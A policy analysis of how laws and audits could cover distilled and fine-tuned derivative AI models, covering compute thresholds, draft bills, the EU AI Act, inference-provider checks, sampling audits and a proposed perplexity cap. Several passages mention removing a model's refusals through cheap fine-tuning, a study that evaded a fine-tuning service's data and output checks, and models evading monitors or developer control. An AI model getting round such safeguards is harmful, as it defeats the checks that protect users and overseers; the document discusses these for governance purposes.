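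The framework would do more about the labs' own small models. Covered developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months on all the models they offer to outsiders. That report would include a distilled model even if it took far less than 10^25 operations to train. Developers would have to publish a separate account of a new covered model's tests only if the model is more dangerous than earlier ones, or has weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability.

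Harvey would be a hard case because the framework has no rule on whether the compute used to train an original model counts toward a model adapted from it. Harvey had more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue in 2026, so it could soon pass the revenue test. Its duties would then depend on whether adapting Kimi K3 counts as developing a model that needs more than 10^25 operations. Harvey would probably be covered if K3's original training counted, but not if only Harvey's own training did.

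The framework treats distillation as a security problem. It proposes channels for developers to tell the government and each other about attempts to copy their models. These would help protect the teacher model's owner but would not require anyone to test the student model.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft has the same threshold of 10^25 operations and a revenue test of $500 million. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon,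 a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The government could not block a derivative for giving customers bad medical or financial advice, however many people used it.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The draft would also override some state laws, which could prevent a state from reviving New York's distillation clause, depending on the final wording. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

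Anthropic's chief executive published a broader outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, at the end of November (Amodei, 2026). It rests on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the labs, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Like the earlier proposals, it focuses on the companies that build the most capable models. It could affect derivatives indirectly, because safer base and teacher models would give other companies a better starting point.

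Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced, so its treatment of derivatives could still change.

### Rules that depend on use

Other laws apply to how a company uses a model, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses as high-risk, including selecting job applicants and judging whether people can get credit. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make sure people can oversee it. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider under the Act and takes on all of these duties.

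The model in the worked example would therefore be subject to far stricter rules if it sorted job applications instead of emails about bills, even with the same parameters. Those rules would also require testing the finished system, where the effects of distillation and fine-tuning show up.

These duties are not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for uses such as hiring and credit now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Derivatives that companies build now could be in service for a year or more before the rules apply to them.

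Some lighter duties started on time. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that from August 2026, banks still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. The email company has the same duty if its model answers customers directly. Customers then learn that they are talking to a machine, but not how it was tested.

Medical device law has based its rules on intended use for much longer. In the United States, software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating patients is generally a medical device, with some exceptions for tools that support doctors. An 8-billion-parameter derivative that looks for tumours in scans would need evidence that it works for that purpose, while the same base model sorting a hospital's emails would not.

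Regular retraining is a problem for any law that requires approval of a finished product. To deal with this, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a device together with a plan that describes what the maker may change later and how it will test each new version. A maker that follows the plan does not need to file a new application each time it retrains. This reduces the cost of repeated evaluations, which was a major factor in the earlier break-even example.

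Use-based rules depend on someone declaring the use. They work fairly well for a hospital or a bank, which regulators already supervise. They are much less effective for a model that anyone can download, since a person who wants help with a cyberattack will not declare that purpose. They also impose almost no requirements on the email sorter. The company would still have to follow ordinary privacy and consumer law, but those laws do not require a safety evaluation of the model.

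### Whether compute thresholds still work

There are good reasons to leave small derivatives out of laws on frontier models. Fine-tuning with one fifteen-thousandth of the original compute is unlikely to add much general ability, and anyone who wants the abilities of an open-weight base model can download it directly. People were also uploading about 4,000 models a day to Hugging Face in early 2026, more than any regulator could review.

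*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws apply to large AI developers instead of to particular models or uses. This would avoid arguments about whether a distilled model is a new model, because a covered lab would be responsible for all its models, small and large. It would deliberately exclude the email company. It would also exclude a small developer whose distilled model became popular, at least until the developer grew.

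The argument against compute thresholds is that a student model can gain abilities that its own training compute does not reflect. In the EU, the student's total excludes the compute used to train its teacher, even if that was 10^26 operations. Better training methods have a similar effect. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need less than 10^25 in a little over two years. In its framework, Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

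California's legislature foresaw part of the problem in its findings for *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it is below 10^25 operations. But the model's abilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise as AI improves. A small model in 2028 might match the frontier models of 2026, including their dangerous abilities, and still fall short of the standard. The Commission could instead designate it for its reach, for example if many businesses used it. A private derivative would be unlikely to qualify on either ground.

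Lawmakers could lower the thresholds, but this would bring in many developers who pose little risk. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, already objects that a threshold of 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would burden smaller companies, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be.

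A lower threshold also fails to separate the derivatives that need testing from the rest, whether or not the count includes inherited compute. If it does, every fine-tuned copy of the 8-billion-parameter model has a total of about 7.2×10^23 operations. A threshold below that figure would cover all of the copies, including thousands of harmless email sorters, and a threshold above it would cover none. If only the new training counts, a company that removes a model's refusals with 1,500 examples has a lower total than one that trains carefully on a billion tokens.

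## Proposals for oversight: where checks could be placed

Compute thresholds cannot separate the derivatives that need testing from harmless ones, so somebody has to examine the models themselves. That could be the parent model's developer, the inference provider, the company deploying the derivative, or an outside body such as a public register or auditor. Each has access to different information.

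| Place of the check | What it can see | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's developer | The base model, and any training data that customers upload to its fine-tuning service | Private copies of open weights, and what buyers do with a closed model's answers | One set of tests, shared by all derivatives |
| Inference provider | The customized models it hosts, their base models and their traffic | Models on a company's own hardware, and often the teacher | A few dollars per model for automatic tests |
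| Deploying company | The whole product, with its instructions, tools and users | How the base model was trained, and incidents at other companies | A separate evaluation for every derivative |
| Register or auditor | Whatever owners declare or let it inspect | Undeclared models | Little per entry, much more per expert audit |

### The parent's developer

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung compare rules for the developers of base models with rules for the companies that modify those models. They expect base developers will have to take on some of the responsibility, for example by building in safeguards and restricting certain modifications. These developers are few and mostly well funded, and an improvement to a popular base model can benefit thousands of models derived from it.

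A developer that keeps its weights private can vet the customers of its fine-tuning service, inspect their data and test each finished model. Even these checks can fail. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and evaded the checks on both the data and the model's answers.

The developer of an open-weight model has to do its safety work before release. For this reason, the EU's voluntary code of practice stresses pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). A licence can add conditions, though many derivatives on Hugging Face carry looser licences than the models they are based on. The developer could also release safety data with the weights, such as harmful prompts, suitable refusals and a test script. Guo and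 colleagues repaired a model with similar data in about 15 minutes, so using such a kit would probably be practical for the email company.

The main objection is that no developer can foresee every modification. Williams and colleagues cite research on cheap ways to improve a finished model. Most of these raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer held responsible for every modification might forbid most of them. Williams and colleagues therefore propose limited duties for base developers, voluntary guidance for everyone, and direct regulation of modifiers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

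Some users have no contact with the developer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models on isolated classified systems without having a relationship with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy.

### The inference provider

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling models at the point where they run. Fifteen of them, including tracing requests to an account, filtering answers and shutting down a deployment, get the highest rating for readiness. That rating means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. The evidence comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, so the ratings may not apply to a smaller provider that hosts customers' derivative models. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed with five.

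Customer checks would resemble those that banks make. Ansari draws on a proposal by Egan and Heim that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI. Verification is harder for inference, which arrives as many small automated requests instead of one large order. Providers can already link requests to an account, but that is not a full identity check. They can also delete their records quickly. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none.

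Testing adapters before hosting them would help more when the company means no harm. When the email company uploads its adapter, the provider could send the same test requests to the adapted model and the base model and compare their refusals. Since 10,000 requests cost about $3, the provider could repeat the test after every retraining.

Incident reports would help identify faults that no single customer can recognise. If 20 companies each report one strange answer, the provider may notice that all 20 use the same base model. OpenAI suggested auditing and incident reporting in a policy paper in April 2026. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, called these good ideas but also pointed to lobbying led by OpenAI's executives (Fortune, 2026). Such reports would fill a gap, because Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm,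 and they suggest that it may be difficult to prove that the modification was responsible.

One objection is that reading customers' requests intrudes on their privacy far more than checking a training run does. Tests before hosting avoid most of this problem because they use the provider's own prompts. A harder objection to answer is that a company can escape the checks by running the model itself. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the llama.cpp software for running models locally, finds that local users still depend on Hugging Face to find, convert and load models. Hugging Face could therefore test each upload automatically, but this would miss private derivatives that are never uploaded.

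The provider may also be dishonest, for example by testing one model and serving another. A secure area of the chip could sign a statement identifying the model that produced an answer. Ansari expects this to be feasible within two to three years, but none of the four providers offers it through its inference service. Ansari does not rate any mechanism as adequate against a provider with the resources of a state.

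### The deploying company

Only the deploying company sees the finished product. It knows whether the model can issue refunds, which instructions the model follows and how it responds to unexpected input from customers. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies could be required to test modified models for new dangerous capabilities and to report risks and incidents. But the company may know little about how others trained the base model, and it would be assessing its own product shortly before launch.

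The objection is that this would cover too many companies. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. A full evaluation for each would be expensive, and the expense would hurt small companies most. Williams and colleagues answer that a law could use criteria to select the few modifications that matter. One sensible criterion is the base model's ability, since a small change to a very capable model can be dangerous. Another might be what the model is allowed to do, which would spare the email sorter a full evaluation.

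### Registers and auditors

A useful register would list each derivative's owner, base model, teacher, provider and latest tests. If someone found a fault in a base model, the register could show who should retest. China's filing system does part of this for services offered to the public. A register could exempt low-risk uses. Its accuracy would depend on owners telling the truth about models that outsiders cannot see.

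Most recent proposals for auditors concern large developers. In a September 2026 essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with about the same access as its own risk assessors. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents. Company-level checks like these could cover all of a lab's smaller models, but not the models that other companies derive from open weights.

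Auditors may also be unable to publish some of what they find. The evaluation group METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Readers get an independent judgment but can't check much of the reasoning. An auditor of ordinary derivative models would face fewer technical secrets but more confidential customer data.

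### How many derivatives an auditor would have to test

An auditor does not have to test every derivative to learn whether a fault is common. If a share p of all derivatives is faulty, a random sample of n contains no faulty ones with probability

(1 − p)^n

For p = 1% and n = 299, this is 0.99^299 ≈ 0.05. If all 299 pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the derivatives are faulty. The required sample size hardly depends on how many derivatives exist, as long as there are far more than 299.

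| Faulty share to rule out | Sample needed, with no failures | Cost at $30,000 per expert audit | Cost at $3 per automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $1.8 million | $177 |
| 1% | 299 | $9 million | $897 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $90 million | $8,985 |

If each expert audit cost $30,000, the invented figure from the break-even example, auditing 100,000 derivatives would cost $3 billion, so experts could realistically audit only a sample.

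Real tests miss some faulty models. If a test detects only 80% of them, 299 passes rule out a faulty share of 1.25% or more, instead of 1%. The sample must also be random, which requires a list of all derivatives. Models volunteered for testing would probably be safer than average, and an auditor that tested every model at one provider would learn mostly about that provider's customers. A provider's own list of hosted models is probably the best starting point, though the results would not apply to models that run elsewhere.

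This method works for common faults, such as when a popular base model loses its refusals after ordinary fine-tuning, but it is nearly useless for finding a single dangerous model. A sample of 299 from 100,000 derivatives has a 0.3% chance of including a particular model, and raising that chance to 95% would require testing 95,000. Even if the sample contains no faulty models, there could still be several hundred among the derivatives. Investigators looking for a model deliberately trained for cyberattacks would do better to follow incident reports and suspicious traffic.

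The auditor could also choose models in proportion to their traffic. If none of the sampled models were faulty, the auditor could estimate an upper bound on the share of tokens that come from faulty models, which is closer to the public's exposure than the share of models that are faulty. But this method would make a dangerous model with a single user even harder to find.

### Whether a derivative can inherit approval

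Regulators could save more by letting a derivative keep its parent's approval if it passes a short set of checks. Williams and colleagues discuss generic drugs and modified aircraft as parallels. A generic drug maker does not repeat the original clinical trials. It generally shows that its product delivers the same active ingredient into the blood at about the same rate and amount, because rate and amount are a good guide to the drug's effects.

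No equally reliable measurement exists for language models. In experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, one candidate, the movement of the refusal direction, was a poor guide to how many refusals a model had lost. A short test can also miss most of the problem, as HarmBench did for the small Gemma model.

Inherited approval would be sound only if researchers showed that the short checks catch nearly all the derivatives that a full evaluation would fail. To be 95% confident that the checks miss fewer than 5% of these failures, researchers would need at least 59 of them under the sampling formula, and the checks would have to catch all 59. If one derivative in ten fails, researchers would have to evaluate about 590 in full, which would cost almost $18 million in the example. Pathmanathan and Huang tested pairings of seven teachers with six students, which is one of the larger sets of its kind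 but far smaller than this.

The study would also have to cover different base models, teachers, prompt formats and later steps such as quantization. The test questions would have to change regularly or stay secret. Otherwise owners could train their models to pass, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that the gains from such training may not carry over to other situations.

As with a lab's own smaller models, the parent's test results for dangerous abilities are better candidates to carry over to a derivative than its results for refusals, which need a new test each time. If the parent cannot carry out an attack, the regulator could accept that result for the derivative after looking at the derivative's training data. The derivative's approval should also lapse when someone finds a serious fault in the parent, since the derivative may share it.

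### The proposal to cap perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of check, on how capable the strongest models may become. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n)·Σ ln p_i )

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of a text with n tokens. A model that gives the correct token a 25% chance every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The part in brackets is the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

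Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

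Perplexity does have an advantage over training compute, because it reflects gains from more efficient methods. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold for a frontier model in California and New York. A law based on compute can therefore miss some of the most capable models.

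Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most important is that developers measure it before reinforcement learning, which now adds much of a model's ability. These are the figures Kaplan gives for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

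| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A lab could also evade the limit at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report. Kaplan also fears that a cap would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

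The numbers are also hard to compare across labs because, as thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, different tokenizers and datasets produce different scores. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's general ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research, and would have outside auditors verify the figures.

### What a cap would mean for student models

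A cap would affect student models mainly by limiting the teacher models they are distilled from. The benefit may be temporary, because OpenAI expects open models to get increasingly close to today's frontier.

The cap would be of very little use for assessing a particular student. A small model usually predicts general text worse than a large one, so it would pass any limit set for frontier models, even if it was excellent at one dangerous task. Developers measure perplexity on the base model, so all derivatives of the same base would have the same score, whether or not their owners had removed the refusals. For example, if Kimi K3.1 Pro really uses the same base as Kimi K3, the two have the same perplexity on this measure, although K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking.

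A cap could even make small models more capable. Faisal reports Kaplan's concern that labs might respond to a cap by building smaller base models and training them more heavily afterwards. Such models would be cheaper to run, so more companies might use them as parents or teachers. Kaplan's test of general ability after training would detect this improvement but could still miss a student that is strong in only one field.

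### Whether narrow models are easier to oversee

One view is that specialization makes oversight easier because a narrow task has clear right and wrong answers. The email company can write down what its sorter should do and test whether it does it. If the sorter correctly files all of 2,995 randomly chosen fraud reports, the company can be 95% confident that it misfiles fewer than one in 1,000. At 400 tokens per email and $0.30 per million tokens, running the test costs about 36 cents, though the company also has to collect and label the emails. No comparable test exists for a general assistant, whose users may ask it anything. The sorter's test result holds only while the emails stay similar, so the company would have to test again when it launches a new product or fraudsters change their methods.

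The opposing view is that large numbers and shared flaws outweigh this advantage. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a model with a 1% chance of a serious fault that testing missed. If the faults are independent, about ten models will be faulty, and it is almost certain that at least one will be. If the models share a base that has a 1% chance of passing a fault to all of them, the expected number of faulty models is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. An auditor could easily find a fault present in all 1,000 by testing a sample, provided that the auditor knew what to test for. Until the fault was found, all 1,000 companies would be exposed to it.

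A model trained for a narrow task keeps much of its base model's knowledge, so one trained to draft refund emails may still answer questions about weapons. Narrow systems are easier to oversee mostly because the software around the model can restrict its inputs and outputs. The same parameters could run both an email sorter and a public chatbot, but the sorter would need only a good test of how it files emails, while the chatbot would need most of the safety tests that a general model needs.
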